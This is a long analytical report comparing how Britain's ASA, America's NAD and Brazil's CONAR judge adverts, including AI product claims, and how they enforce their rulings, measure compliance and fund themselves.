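The substantiation rule treats a product demonstration such as Google's Gemini video as a factual claim, because viewers will assume that the product can do what the video shows at roughly the speed shown. Google would have had to prove that Gemini could do this. It avoided a ruling by unlisting the video, so other AI companies have no decision from this case on how much they can edit a demonstration.

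Apple's case did produce a decision. Finding out when Apple had released each feature required no laboratory testing, so the dispute was about what customers would understand from the words "Available Now". NAD classified the case under both express and implied claims. The result was mixed, meaning that Apple supported some of its claims. BBB National Programs' lesson for other advertisers was not to imply that AI features are available when they are not.

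Microsoft's case, over the Copilot assistant in its Microsoft 365 office software, dealt more directly with the quality of evidence. Microsoft claimed an objective productivity gain, but its study had measured only how productive users felt, so NAD recommended modifying the claim. Microsoft could have used the same study to support a narrower claim, such as that most users in its survey felt more productive. The *National Law Review* article concludes more broadly that companies need reliable tests or data on actual results to support claims about an AI product's productivity, efficiency or accuracy.

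This standard is useful, and demanding for AI. People who use an AI tool can easily feel they are working faster without finishing sooner, and a survey would count that feeling as a success. NAD could see the problem just by comparing the advert's claim with what the study had measured, which required no expertise in how Copilot works.

In 2025, NAD also examined two baby monitors advertised for their AI features. It recommended changes to claims for the Tiny Traveler AI Classic and administratively closed the CuboAI case. In any of these cases, a company that said nothing about a danger would have had no claim about it to substantiate.

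CONAR's best-known AI case involved a 2023 Volkswagen commercial marking the company's 70 years in Brazil. Volkswagen used AI to recreate the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982, and showed her singing a duet with her daughter, Maria Rita. Some consumers complained that it was disrespectful to put a dead artist in a car advert, and others that the commercial did not tell viewers it used AI.

The Ethics Council dismissed the case in August 2023. On the charge of disrespect, it gave weight to the consent of the singer's heirs and to the fact that the advert showed her singing, as she had in life. Its members disagreed about disclosure, and the majority noted that no specific rule required advertisers to tell viewers that they had used AI.

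The substantiation rule could not settle this case, because Volkswagen had made no factual claim that a document could prove or disprove. CONAR had to decide what was decent and what viewers deserved to know. NAD would probably not have taken the complaint about respect, since its procedures exclude questions of taste and morality. As a private body with its own code, CONAR could have written a new disclosure rule without waiting for legislators, but the majority would not hold Volkswagen to a rule that did not exist when the commercial ran.

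## How rulings are enforced without legal force

An advertiser that loses a case at the ASA, NAD or CONAR can keep running the advert without breaching any legal order. None of the three can fine the advertiser or bar it from the trade, whereas FINRA, the private body that oversees American securities brokers, can bar its members. The advertising bodies instead apply pressure in steps. The ASA reports that the vast majority of advertisers agree to follow its rulings, partly to protect their reputations.

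| | Britain | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Published ruling | Published summary and press release | Warning |
| | Name on a public list of firms that have not complied | Compliance review | Recommendation to change the advert |
| | Media owners, search engines and platforms refuse the advert | Report to the platforms that carry the advert | Recommendation that the media stop running the advert |
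| | Loss of trade privileges, compulsory vetting | Referral to the FTC or another authority | Public notice of defiance |
| Strongest | Referral to Trading Standards or Ofcom | Legal action by that authority | Action by public authorities or courts under consumer law |

### Publicity

The ASA puts the most work into publicity. If a company keeps a misleading claim on its own website or social media accounts, the ASA adds its name to a public list, with details of the problem, and optimises the page to appear when shoppers search for the company. It can also buy search adverts that name the company. Influencers who routinely hide that they are advertising go on a separate list for up to three months, and the ASA can run adverts about them on the same platform. These warnings can reach people who would never look up an ASA ruling.

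NAD does less, partly because neither side in a case may use the decision to promote itself. In 2025 the phone company AT&T ran an advert that added up NAD's past findings against its rival T-Mobile. AT&T (2025) counted at least 16 in four years. NAD sent a letter demanding that AT&T take the advert down, and AT&T sued for a declaration that it could speak truthfully about T-Mobile's record. NAD's parent withdrew the letter in December and AT&T dropped the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit*.

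The count comes from a competitor, and T-Mobile may have followed every ruling and then made a different doubtful claim. Still, publishing the decisions evidently did not stop T-Mobile from losing more cases.

### Gatekeepers and trade penalties

A gatekeeper is a business that can help enforce a ruling by refusing to deal with an advertiser, such as a broadcaster or platform that declines an advert. In Britain, the Committee of Advertising Practice sends Ad Alerts to its media-owner members, advising them to withhold advertising space from a firm. The Advertising Standards Authority also asks search engines to remove paid adverts that break the rules or link to pages that do, and works with social media companies to take down posts.

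British television and radio broadcasters must enforce Advertising Standards Authority rulings as a condition of their licences, so they have to withdraw, change or reschedule an advert even if the advertiser disagrees with the decision.

CAP can also ask Royal Mail to withdraw a company's bulk discount, which may price it out of direct mail. An advertiser that has seriously or persistently broken the rules on taste, decency or social responsibility may have to submit its posters for vetting for up to two years. The CAP team that checks the posters also gives free, confidential advice to any advertiser who asks. CAP can ask its members to disqualify adverts from industry awards, which punishes the agency as well as the client.

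CAP's members impose these penalties but do not choose the targets. Under CAP's *Compliance Procedures*, a staff team handles individual cases, which the member bodies do not see or take part in. Without this separation, a trade association could use the penalties against its members' competitors.

NAD has no such committee behind it. It reports adverts to the platforms it has an arrangement with, and each platform checks them against its own advertising policies, as BBB National Programs explains using Facebook as an example. A platform can therefore disagree with NAD or do nothing. NAD usually announces these reports together with a referral to the FTC. It did this with the pencil maker Larose, which refused to take part in a case about its "Proudly Made in USA" claim, according to the National Law Review.

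Some advertisers probably have more to fear from the platforms they sell on than from a government agency. Two of the companies that NAD referred in 2025 were Shenzhen sellers of replacement filters for air purifiers. An American agency would struggle to collect a penalty from a small Chinese seller, but an online marketplace could remove its listings in a day.

CONAR depends on the media even more. Article 50 of the Brazilian code sets out four penalties in rising order: a warning, a recommendation to change the advert, a recommendation that the media stop running it, and a public notice of CONAR's position when someone has not followed a decision. CONAR often uses the third. Of the 131 decisions from 2024 that Machado Meyer examined, 56 suspended the advert, 48 recommended changes, 26 dismissed the complaint and one gave a warning. The recommendation to stop running an advert carries weight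 because the associations of newspapers, broadcasters and billboard owners signed the code, so CONAR is asking media businesses to do what their own representatives have accepted.

The notice of defiance can name the agency and the media outlet as well as the advertiser. An outlet that keeps running a suspended advert risks its reputation for one customer's business.

Gatekeepers everywhere lose money when they turn an advert away, and they have little control over what a company says on its own website. The ASA uses its public list and search adverts to try to make up for that lack of control.

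### The British backstops and the ASA's legal status

When its own sanctions fail, the ASA can refer an advertiser to Trading Standards. It names the firms it refers on its *Trading Standards referrals* page, which brings them more bad publicity. Trading Standards decides independently whether to investigate or act, so the ASA cannot guarantee that defiance will lead to court.

Ofcom has more power because it licenses the companies that carry the adverts. If a broadcaster persistently runs adverts that break the code, the ASA can refer it to Ofcom, which can fine it or take away its licence. Since December 2021 the ASA has also been the co-regulator for adverts controlled by UK-regulated video-sharing platforms. Ofcom can fine these platforms or restrict their services. In both cases the penalty falls on the company carrying the advert rather than the advertiser. A broadcaster earns little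 from any one advert compared with the value of its licence, so it has almost no reason to take the advertiser's side.

The ASA's status as the "established means" of controlling misleading adverts lets it act on them first, but it cannot enforce its rulings in court. An advertiser that ignores a ruling is liable only if its advert also broke the law. Advertisers can, however, challenge the ASA in court. In a submission to a parliamentary group on crypto, ASA (2022) listed judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a body with public functions acted lawfully, among the checks on its system.

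The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 strengthened the law behind the ASA without giving the ASA any new power. The Act replaced regulations from 2008 and carried forward their ban on unfair commercial practices, including misleading adverts. Its larger change was to penalties. Before April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition and consumer regulator, had to go to court to enforce consumer law. It can now decide a case itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Courts can impose penalties on the same scale in cases brought by other enforcers, such as Trading Standards.

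Northern Ireland's official business advice service, in *Comply with advertising standards*, lists the CMA and Ofcom as the ASA's backstops, while the ASA lists Trading Standards and Ofcom.

### Brazil's consumer code and courts

CONAR's backstop is a general law, Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990, which bans misleading and abusive advertising and makes whoever paid for an advert prove that it is true. Without waiting for CONAR, consumer agencies can fine the advertiser or order a corrective advert, and prosecutors can sue on behalf of the public. Publishing a misleading advert can also be a crime. Pasqualotto and Cauduro (2016), in *Sistemas de autorregulamentação da publicidade*, summarise the usual arguments about this kind of state control, that the state has specialist agencies and can compel people but is slow, formal and poor at keeping up with the market.

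The link between CONAR's rulings and public authorities has been loose. In 2024, after suspending three adverts for supplements that promised to cure type 2 diabetes, a CONAR chamber passed a motion asking for a way to send such decisions to public authorities, especially the health regulator Anvisa and prosecutors, so such referrals were probably not routine. The agreements that CONAR signed with the government in 2025 and 2026 make it easier to pass on information, but a prosecutor still has to decide that the case is worth bringing.

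In 2015 Brazil's highest court declared the self-regulation of beer and wine adverts sufficiently effective and accepted private control as a valid alternative to legislation, according to ICAS's *Various forms of official recognition for advertising self-regulation* (2019). The judgment protected CONAR's private system from the argument that Congress had to replace it, but did not oblige any brewer to obey CONAR.

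### How often the law recognises self-regulation

ICAS surveyed its 24 member bodies in November 2019 and received 20 replies. In 60% of the respondents' markets, a law or other official text recognised advertising self-regulation. ICAS advises caution with the figure, because many of the texts cover only certain adverts, such as those for alcohol, or only part of what the self-regulatory body does.

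The caution is justified because the 60% includes countries where the law does nothing to support an ordinary ruling. ICAS lists 12 markets, and the United States is among them only because a rule on children's online privacy refers to self-regulatory guidelines. No American law mentions a body like NAD. Britain qualifies through the Communications Act 2003, which covers broadcasting but not posters or newspapers. The survey also reached only half as many bodies as ICAS had counted worldwide two years earlier.

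A few countries go much further. Dutch law requires every media service that carries advertising to follow the private code and join the body that applies it. In Peru, a 2019 decree allows the authorities to reduce or cancel fines and inspections when a company adopts a self-regulatory solution.

The share of private bodies that had agreements with public authorities was also 60%, but the countries were not all the same. Brazil, Chile and Portugal had agreements without recognition in law, while New Zealand, South Africa and the United States had recognition but no agreements. Spain's body had signed 32 agreements. ICAS, which represents private bodies and so has an interest in the claim, insists that they can work well without either kind of support. It can point to Canada, whose large and long-established system has no recognition in law.

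### What the FTC does with a referral

If an advertiser does not give a substantive reply or does not comply with a decision, NAD usually refers the case to the FTC, though it can choose another authority, such as the Food and Drug Administration or a state attorney general. According to LexBlog, Laura Brett regarded every referral as a failure of the self-regulatory process when she ran NAD.

The FTC says it gives NAD's referrals priority. NAD sends its file to the FTC's advertising division, where the chief of staff reads it first and has handled most referrals on her own. An FTC lawyer contacts the company and encourages it to go back to NAD. If the company refuses, FTC staff review the claims under the FTC's own legal standards and may open a formal investigation or take no action. The FTC publishes the outcome on its website.

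Mary Engle, then the FTC's associate director for advertising practices and now a senior executive at BBB National Programs, gave figures for the 50 referrals the FTC received between January 2011 and August 2016. The law firm Kelley Drye reported her figures in *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission's Handling of Referrals*.

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
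| Company returned to NAD at the FTC's urging | 22% |
| Outcome unclear, or staff took no action | 22% |
| Staff resolved the matter without an investigation | 20% |
| Still under review | 14% |
| Formal investigation, later closed | 8% |
| Related to an existing FTC investigation or lawsuit | 8% |
| Law enforcement action | 2% |
| No action because of litigation elsewhere | 2% |

The shares of the 50 referrals add up to 98%, so one referral seems to be missing. The 2% for law enforcement is a single company, probably COORGA Nutraceuticals, which sold a supplement that supposedly got rid of grey hair. NAD referred the company in December 2013, the FTC sued in May 2015, and in September 2016 it announced that the defendants would pay $391,335.

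In BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019), NAD lawyer Alexander Goldman counted the outcomes of cases that NAD had referred to the FTC. Excluding open cases and those outside the FTC's jurisdiction, there were 38 referrals from 2015 to 2018. The advertiser returned to NAD in 13 and changed or dropped the advert in 14. The FTC took no action in eight and closed three more after looking at evidence that NAD had not seen. Goldman concluded that defying NAD is a bad gamble. The figures support this if having to deal with the FTC counts as losing, but Goldman lists no case among the 38 that ended in a penalty.

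A telephone call from FTC staff seems to be the main means of enforcement. Smile Prep, a website that reviewed teeth aligners and earned commission from some of their makers, lost at NAD in December 2022 and on appeal in March 2023. It then refused to improve its disclosure any further and told the appeal board that it looked forward to working with the FTC on a fair approach to all such sites. After FTC staff explained the possible consequences, the company returned to the appeal board and added a prominent notice that it had an economic motive for its recommendations, and the case was closed (JD Supra, *Company Complies with NARB Decision*).

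A company that returns to NAD may still win part of its case. In September 2023, NAD referred SBLA Beauty for failing to give a substantive reply about a wand the company advertised as an at-home eyelift. More than 16 months later, in February 2025, NAD supported some of the claims and recommended dropping others, including the message that the wand could match cosmetic surgery, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Efficacy Claims for The Eye Lift Wand* (2025).

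The FTC sometimes disagrees with NAD about whether a case deserves attention. NAD told the maker of Arm & Hammer cat-litter pans to stop advertising "Built-In Antimicrobial Protection", and the appeal board referred the company to the FTC, which decided not to act (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's January Closing Letters*).

### The referrals of 2025 and the Rascals case

NAD referred 12 of the 143 cases it closed in 2025, or about 8%. It averaged 12 referrals a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *NAD 2024 Annual Report*. One year of data is too little to show that defiance is rising again, especially since the 12 referrals had quite different causes.

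When AT&T challenged another of T-Mobile's claims before the National Advertising Division (NAD), T-Mobile refused to take part. It said that the claim was true but that it no longer trusted the process to keep its evidence confidential while AT&T was suing NAD's parent organization (MediaPost's *T-Mobile Refuses To Participate In NAD Proceeding*). NAD referred T-Mobile to the FTC, state attorneys general and platforms without having decided whether the claim was misleading.

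Four of the 12 followed compliance reviews, including the case involving diaper maker Rascals. Procter & Gamble, which owns Pampers, had challenged several of Rascals' claims. In the decision, listed for April 2025, NAD recommended that Rascals drop or modify "Parents are Happier with Rascals" and a claim to more than 210,000 five-star reviews, and Rascals agreed. It also promised to permanently give up the claim "12 hours of advanced leak protection", so NAD never examined whether that claim was true.

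In August Procter & Gamble complained that the claims were still on Rascals' website. The line about happier parents had stayed up for five months after the case ended. Rascals had audited its reviews and reworded that line, and had replaced the leak claim with "up to 12 hours of protection". It argued that the replacement was a new claim, outside the scope of a compliance review.

NAD disagreed, finding the new leak claim substantially similar to the old one, and recommended that Rascals drop it. It also faulted the reworded review claim and a disclosure placed in a small footnote on product listings. Rascals refused to drop the words "up to 12 hours". BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Rascals to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) announced on 1 December that NAD would refer the matter to the FTC and to the platforms where the adverts ran.

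Rascals may have a better case at the FTC than it had at NAD. NAD was enforcing a promise, and "up to 12 hours" looks very much like an attempt to get around it. The FTC would have to decide whether the claim misleads parents, which nobody had tested. In July 2026 the newest resolution letter on the FTC's list appeared to be the one about Smile Prep, so the FTC had apparently not published an outcome for any company referred in 2025, including Rascals.

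### When defiance pays

A simple inequality describes the choice that these companies face. Let B be the profit from keeping the advert, R the loss of media space and reputation, q the chance that the public authority acts, and S the penalty if it does. A company that cares only about money complies when

B < R + q × S

In an invented example, an advert earns a company 2 million (B). Defying a ruling against it costs the company 0.5 million (R), plus a penalty of 5 million (S) with probability q. If q is 0.2, the expected penalty is 1 million and defiance costs 1.5 million in total, which is less than the advert earns, so the company defies the ruling. If q is 0.4, defiance costs 2.5 million and the company complies. The company is better off complying once q exceeds 0.3.

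If gatekeepers could push R above 2 million, the company would comply even if q were zero, making the authority unnecessary. A British television advertiser is close to this position because the broadcaster has to take the advert off the air. A company that sells mainly through its own website loses much less, so whether it complies depends more on the authority.

The American figures for q are low. If q counts only enforcement, Engle's figures put it at one case in 50, or 0.02, and the expected penalty in the invented example falls to 0.1 million. On that calculation a company should ignore the FTC, yet many gave way after a call. One reason may be that S includes more than a fine, such as legal bills, demands for internal documents and the risk of an injunction that ends the advert anyway. Another is that the call raises the company's estimate of q, because it now knows that an official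 has its file.

Fines alone would not explain why companies comply with self-regulatory rulings. FTC letters to rental software firms in early 2026 warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026), but the FTC can generally seek such sums only when a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power that the FTC had used to recover $11.2 billion for consumers over five years (Association of National Advertisers, 2024). Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a company with a turnover of £50 million could face a fine of £5 million, though this will change its behaviour only if it expects the authorities to act.

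The inequality also leaves out time. Because the FTC usually invites a company to return to NAD before doing anything else, a company can refuse NAD's recommendation, keep advertising, and comply once the FTC contacts it. Conair agreed to stop calling its Cuisinart range "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen" only after a referral, and the FTC closed the case two months later. A company that plans to do this may never face S.

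Large companies that bring cases against their rivals have a reason to respect NAD's decisions, since they need those rivals to do the same. Newcomers have less reason to comply. About two-thirds of the referrals that BBB National Programs reported for 2017 and 2018 involved advertisers that had never taken part in a NAD case before.

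## How well advertisers comply

Compliance can mean that a firm obeys a ruling made against it, or that the market as a whole follows the code, including the many firms that have never faced a case. A self-regulatory body can measure the first from its own files, but measuring the second requires collecting adverts and judging them. The ASA puts the first at 97%, while its studies of the second range from 20% to almost 100%, depending on the adverts.

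### Obeying a ruling

The ASA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) lists 97% of formal investigations as "enforced" from January to June 2025, one of its performance indicators. That is up from 92% in the same months of 2024 and equal to the ASA's target. The ASA published 112 rulings in those six months. If the percentage refers to them, about three were not enforced.

The ASA calculated the 97% figure itself and did not define "enforced", which might cover both an advertiser that willingly changed its advert and one whose post a platform took down. But the ASA also reported in the same list that it had missed targets, including its planned number of rulings, so it was not publishing only good news. The figure excludes informal investigations, in which the advertiser has already promised to fix the problem. Because formal cases include the more reluctant advertisers, 97% is more impressive than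 it would be for all cases.

ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* records that advertisers amended or removed 22,383 adverts that year, and that 25,397 adverts drew complaints. The ratio of the two figures, 88%, is not a compliance rate, because the ASA found many of the amended adverts through monitoring and they never drew a complaint. In the first half of the year, only 197 of the amended adverts were for anything other than prescription medicines, so the annual total probably consists mostly of medicine adverts that the ASA found in sweeps.

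BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) says only that "a high percentage" of advertisers take part and comply. The trade magazine Natural Products Insider's *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising* puts voluntary compliance at around 95%. That figure covers NAD, its appeal board and a sister programme for direct selling, in which individual sellers recruit customers and often other sellers. The sister programme referred only one of its 75 cases to the government in 2024, so including it probably raises the average.

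The case tables in the annual reports allow a rough check. NAD recommended changes to adverts in 86 cases in 2024 and 86 in 2025. Over the two years it made 21 referrals to public authorities, five of them after a compliance review. If only those five count as failures, about 97% of advertisers complied. If the other 16 referrals count too, many of which involved companies that refused to take part, the rate drops to about 89%. The magazine's 95% lies between the two. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies that never took part should count as non-compliant.

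Advertisers' record looks worse in compliance reviews. NAD closed 24 in each year, so the five referrals are about 10% of the reviews. Reviews are a biased sample, because a competitor usually requests one after seeing a claim that should have been removed. The 97% figure is biased the other way, because it counts an advertiser as compliant if its rival never checks again.

The monitoring figures from CONAR (2025) cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate. Dividing the notices it sent by the social media posts it checked would be misleading, because the notices also covered television and illegal betting sites. Machado Meyer's count of CONAR decisions shows how often CONAR suspended adverts, but not how quickly the media stopped running them or whether the advertisers soon ran something similar.

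### Alcohol adverts

The ASA has begun to judge large samples of adverts to learn how a whole market behaves. Its *Pulse Report* (2025) gives results for nearly 6,000 paid alcohol adverts. A large language model screened the adverts, then staff reviewed those it flagged and a sample of those it passed. The ASA had given the model the rules, examples of past rulings and the principles its staff use.

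For drinks above 0.5% alcohol, the ASA estimated that 96% of adverts very likely complied, 2% very likely did not and 2% were borderline, each with a margin of error of one percentage point. About 40% of the model's flags were correct, and it caught about 65% of the problem adverts. Staff judged 101 adverts likely to break the rules. If those were only 65% of the total, the real number would be nearer 155, or 2.6% of the sample, still within the ASA's published range of 1% to 3%.

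Adverts for alcohol-free drinks did far worse, with possible problems in about 48%. Nearly all of these lacked the clear statement of strength that the code requires. The ASA noticed that many came from smaller and newer companies, which it suspected did not know the rule. CAP published a reminder in November 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

The study's main weakness is that it looked only at paid adverts. In the first half of 2025, 84% of the adverts that the ASA got advertisers to amend or withdraw were unpaid, such as posts on a company's own account.

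A later study that included such posts found more problems. British rules forbid alcohol and gambling adverts from giving a prominent part to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) covers about 13,000 adverts from the second half of 2025, of which 4,841 showed faces. Software picked out people who might be under 30, and staff then judged their ages. Among adverts with faces, 2.5% of those for alcohol were clear breaches and 10.8% were possible ones, compared with 0.4% and 3.4% for gambling. Posts in which a brand shared its customers' own pictures carried the most risk, perhaps because they had been checked less carefully than paid campaigns.

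The ASA chose popular brands with links to youth culture and advertisers with a history of breaking the rules, so the general breach rate is probably lower. The compliance rate for alcohol is 86.7% if possible breaches count as breaches and 97.5% if they don't.

### Influencers

The ASA's largest exercise on influencers has a smaller basis than its headline suggests. It collected posts from 509 accounts between July and October 2024, but according to the ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), the estimate that 57% of influencer adverts were properly labelled comes from only 212 of them, which it had picked at random:

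1. The ASA selected 3,734 items from the random accounts.
2. An AI model set aside 1,715 of them as unlikely to be advertising.
3. Staff reviewed the other 2,019 and judged 769 to be likely adverts.
4. Of the 769, they found 438 properly labelled and 331 not.

Of the likely adverts, 9% had an unclear label, such as "gifted", and 34% had none, which leaves 57% clearly labelled. The true rate may well be lower, because staff gave influencers the benefit of the doubt when past rulings did not settle a case, and reviewers will not recognise an advert that hides its sponsor well enough.

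The annual report calls 57% a clear improvement on the 35% the ASA found in 2021, but the two samples differ. The 2021 study covered 122 Instagram accounts that critics said the ASA had chosen because of complaints, while the 57% comes from a random sample that includes TikTok. When the ASA rechecked the original 122 accounts in 2024, 49% of their adverts were properly labelled. Comparing the same accounts is a better measure of progress, though the method had changed and those accounts were posting far fewer stories. Some of the improvement is probably real, and the ASA credits part of it to its own enforcement.

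Accounts that had recently attracted complaints or sanctions labelled their adverts less often than the randomly chosen accounts. Complaints therefore lead the ASA toward worse offenders, so a compliance rate based on complained-about accounts will understate compliance across the market.

Travel was among the worst subjects for labelling, and the ASA returned to it in November 2025. It judged 276 posts to be travel adverts and found that 20% were properly labelled and 69% were not labelled at all (ASA, *Travel Influencer Disclosure*, 2026). Some influencers had taken a free trip in return for posts, which the ASA treats as payment. The sample was hand-picked from a sector the ASA already thought was bad at labelling, so it can't show that labelling in general has declined since 2024.

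### Airlines, travel agents and the choice of denominator

The best result concerns airlines. In 2023 the ASA published five rulings against airline adverts that implied that flying was sustainable or protected the climate. The law firm CMS noted in *Environmental claims continue to be a key focus area for the ASA* that two of three airlines that lost in a single week had not tried to prove their claims, and one of these had not engaged with the ASA at all. CMS wondered whether some big companies had decided that making a misleading green claim was worth losing a case.

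The ASA then monitored about 140,000 adverts by air travel companies for claims like those in the rulings. It found five that broke the rules, all from one advertiser, which removed them and promised not to repeat the language (the ASA's *Clearing the air*). The five earlier cases apparently changed how the whole industry advertised, including companies not involved in them.

That is a success, but "5 in 140,000" overstates it. Most airline adverts probably offer a fare to a destination and make no claim about the climate, so they could not have broken these rules. The figure also covers only claims similar to those in the five rulings, so it might miss an airline that invented a new misleading phrase.

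The ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) covers 362,000 paid adverts from major agents between August 2024 and June 2025. Only 319 made any environmental claim, and 213 of those, from 23 advertisers, were likely to break the rules. Those 213 are 0.06% of all the adverts but 67% of the ones that made a green claim. The second figure is a better guide to how well travel agents follow the rules on green claims, because the other adverts made none. The ASA has not published the number of airline adverts that made a green claim, so nobody can work out the equivalent rate for airlines.

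Advertisers can also comply by dropping claims. An airline that deletes the word "sustainable" has stopped misleading people and gives up very little. The ASA suggested that one reason travel agents avoid green claims is that they are unsure how to make them. If so, the rules may also be discouraging some true and useful claims.

### What outside researchers find

Academics who study alcohol advertising report much higher rates of rule-breaking than the ASA does. *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code Governing the Content of Beer Advertising* (Babor, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) examined all 289 beer adverts shown nationally during the American college basketball tournament from 1999 to 2008. Fifteen public health professionals rated the adverts against the brewers' own code. Between 35% and 74% of them broke it, depending on the version of the code and the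 method of scoring.

These were American television adverts judged under a different code, so the gap with the ASA's 96% does not show that either side is wrong. The result also depends on who judges the adverts. Public health specialists are likely to see harm in party scenes that a brewer would consider harmless, while ASA staff are used to deciding whether a ruling would survive a challenge. The beer adverts most often broke the rules against linking drinking with social success and against content that appeals to people under 21. The ASA put British adverts that raised similar concerns in its borderline group. If its staff had counted every hint that drink makes a night more fun as a breach, the British compliance rate would have been lower, but the borderline group is too small to close the gap on its own.

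*Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications. All 44 of the studies that examined the content of adverts found some that could harm children or adolescents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a large enough sample will nearly always contain a bad advert. More worryingly, young people saw more alcohol advertising over time even though companies became better at keeping to the industry's limits on how young an audience could be, so the limits failed to prevent the increase.

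Research on food advertising has produced the same split. *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) found that industry-sponsored reports described very high adherence to voluntary codes, while peer-reviewed studies still found a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Both findings can be true, because industry reports usually check whether companies kept their promises, while academic studies check what children see.

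*Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) found that 80.5% of the foods advertised in American children's television programmes in 2013 belonged to the poorest nutritional category, with no significant improvement since food companies began to regulate themselves. The paper blamed weak nutritional standards and the many companies that had not joined the self-regulation programme. A company could keep its pledge and still advertise sugary cereal if the pledge allowed it.

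Guimarães, Mais and colleagues (2020), in *Ultra-processed food and beverage advertising on Brazilian television*, recorded Brazil's three most popular free channels on eight days in April 2018. More than 90% of the food adverts included an ultra-processed product, such as a soft drink or packaged snack. The study covered general television rather than only children's programmes, and did not check adverts against the code of CONAR, Brazil's advertising self-regulatory body. The code forbids adverts from telling children directly to buy something, but does not ban adverts for ultra-processed food. The study is therefore poor evidence of whether advertisers obey CONAR, though it is good evidence of what Brazilian families see.

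These disagreements arise mainly because the two sides measure different things. The industry's bodies tend to count breaches of their existing rules, as their own staff interpret them, across all the adverts in a market. Outside researchers often choose the adverts that worry them most and judge them by the harm the rules were meant to prevent. The researchers' measure matters more for deciding whether a voluntary system is enough, but a low score on it may call for better rules rather than better enforcement.

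### Where compliance is high

The British studies are the easiest to compare because the same body applied the same code in all of them. The table lists each result with three conditions. The yes and no entries are rough judgments.

| Adverts | Few, easily identified firms | Precise rule | Cheap to detect | Share that appeared compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, claims like those in the 2023 rulings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 100% of all adverts |
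| Gambling adverts showing faces | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | 96% |
| Paid alcohol adverts | Partly | Partly | Yes | 96% |
| Influencer adverts | No | Yes | No | 57% |
| Alcohol-free drinks | No | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Travel agents' green claims | Yes | No | Yes | 33% |
| Influencers' travel adverts | No | Yes | No | 20% |

Each group with low compliance lacks at least one of the conditions. Labelling an influencer's advert takes one word, but anyone with a phone can become an influencer, and outsiders often can't see that the influencer received money or a free holiday. The rule on alcohol-free drinks is just as simple, and software can check it, but new companies keep entering the market without having read the code. The travel agents were large companies, and a search for words such as "green" and "eco" found their claims, but unlike the airlines, they had no ruling on their own trade that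 listed the phrases to avoid. They had to work out for themselves how much evidence "a greener way to travel" requires.

Seven groups are too few to prove that these conditions cause high compliance. The groups differ in other ways, including how much an advertiser gains by breaking the rule. An influencer may lose followers by writing "Ad" on a post, while an airline can still sell seats without calling a flight sustainable. Gambling companies also need a licence from a public regulator, which gives them a reason to be careful that most influencers don't have.

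Cheap detection matters partly because investigating ads carefully is expensive. A formal investigation cost the ASA an average of £1,767 in the first half of 2025. A body can afford to check a whole market only if software can do most of the sorting, and software sorts best when the rule names something specific to look for.

The American beer adverts are a test of how much compliance the other two conditions can produce without a precise rule. A few large brewers made most of the adverts, and anyone with a television could record them. Yet the public health raters found breaches in at least a third, mostly of rules that depend on how a viewer interprets a scene.

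## Who pays, who judges and the charge of capture

Most figures on advertiser compliance come from the self-regulatory bodies, and the advertising industry funds all three. That alone makes people suspect capture. How serious the suspicion is depends on where the people who decide cases come from and whether they know who is paying.

### The British levy

When a media agency books a £1,000 poster campaign, it adds £1 to the client's invoice and passes the money each quarter to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance, or Asbof. A sister board, Basbof, receives the same 0.1% on television and radio advertising, and Royal Mail collects 0.2% on direct mail. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the boards nor the ASA know which advertisers pay. The levy is voluntary, but the ASA judges advertisers who refuse to pay the same way as those who do. An advertiser facing a bad ruling therefore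 cannot threaten to stop paying, because the ASA would not know if it did.

This funding arrangement protects the ASA from pressure by one company but not by the industry as a whole. If the agencies stopped adding the levy to their invoices, the ASA would run out of money.

The ASA received £12.57 million in 2025, of which £11.12 million came through the two boards, according to its *2025 Financial Report* (2026). It spent £12.71 million, about three-quarters of it on staff, and made a small loss for the third year running. RPC's *Online Advertising Taskforce* puts British advertising spending that year at about £46 billion. A 0.1% levy on all of it would have raised £46 million, about four times what the ASA got from the boards.

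Much of the missing money is online, where about three-quarters of British advertising spending now goes. The levy depends on media agencies to add it, but a shopkeeper who buys search adverts directly from Google has no agency. Google has let such customers opt in to the levy since 2016. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, warned in the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025* that the industry and the platforms "cannot take for granted their stake in their own regulation".

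Asbof set up a taskforce in 2026 to design a new funding model because the current one has barely changed since 1974. Google and Meta gave extra money to keep the system stable in the meantime, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*.

This rescue weakens the main protection in the British system, because the ASA knows that Google and Meta are paying. Both companies carry adverts that the ASA judges, and it relies on them to take bad adverts down. Platforms had already paid the ASA £1.03 million, or 8% of its income, through its European umbrella body in 2025, and some also contribute directly to Asbof. Nothing suggests that the money has bought a ruling, but the ASA would find it awkward to criticise a platform publicly while discussing next year's budget with it.

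Asbof wants the big platforms to add the levy to the bills of advertisers who buy from them directly. This would raise more money and make individual payers anonymous again, but the platforms would still decide whether to collect it. Stephen Woodford, who runs the Advertising Association, argues in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* for a ten-year, index-linked model. A settlement that long would give the platforms fewer chances to bargain.

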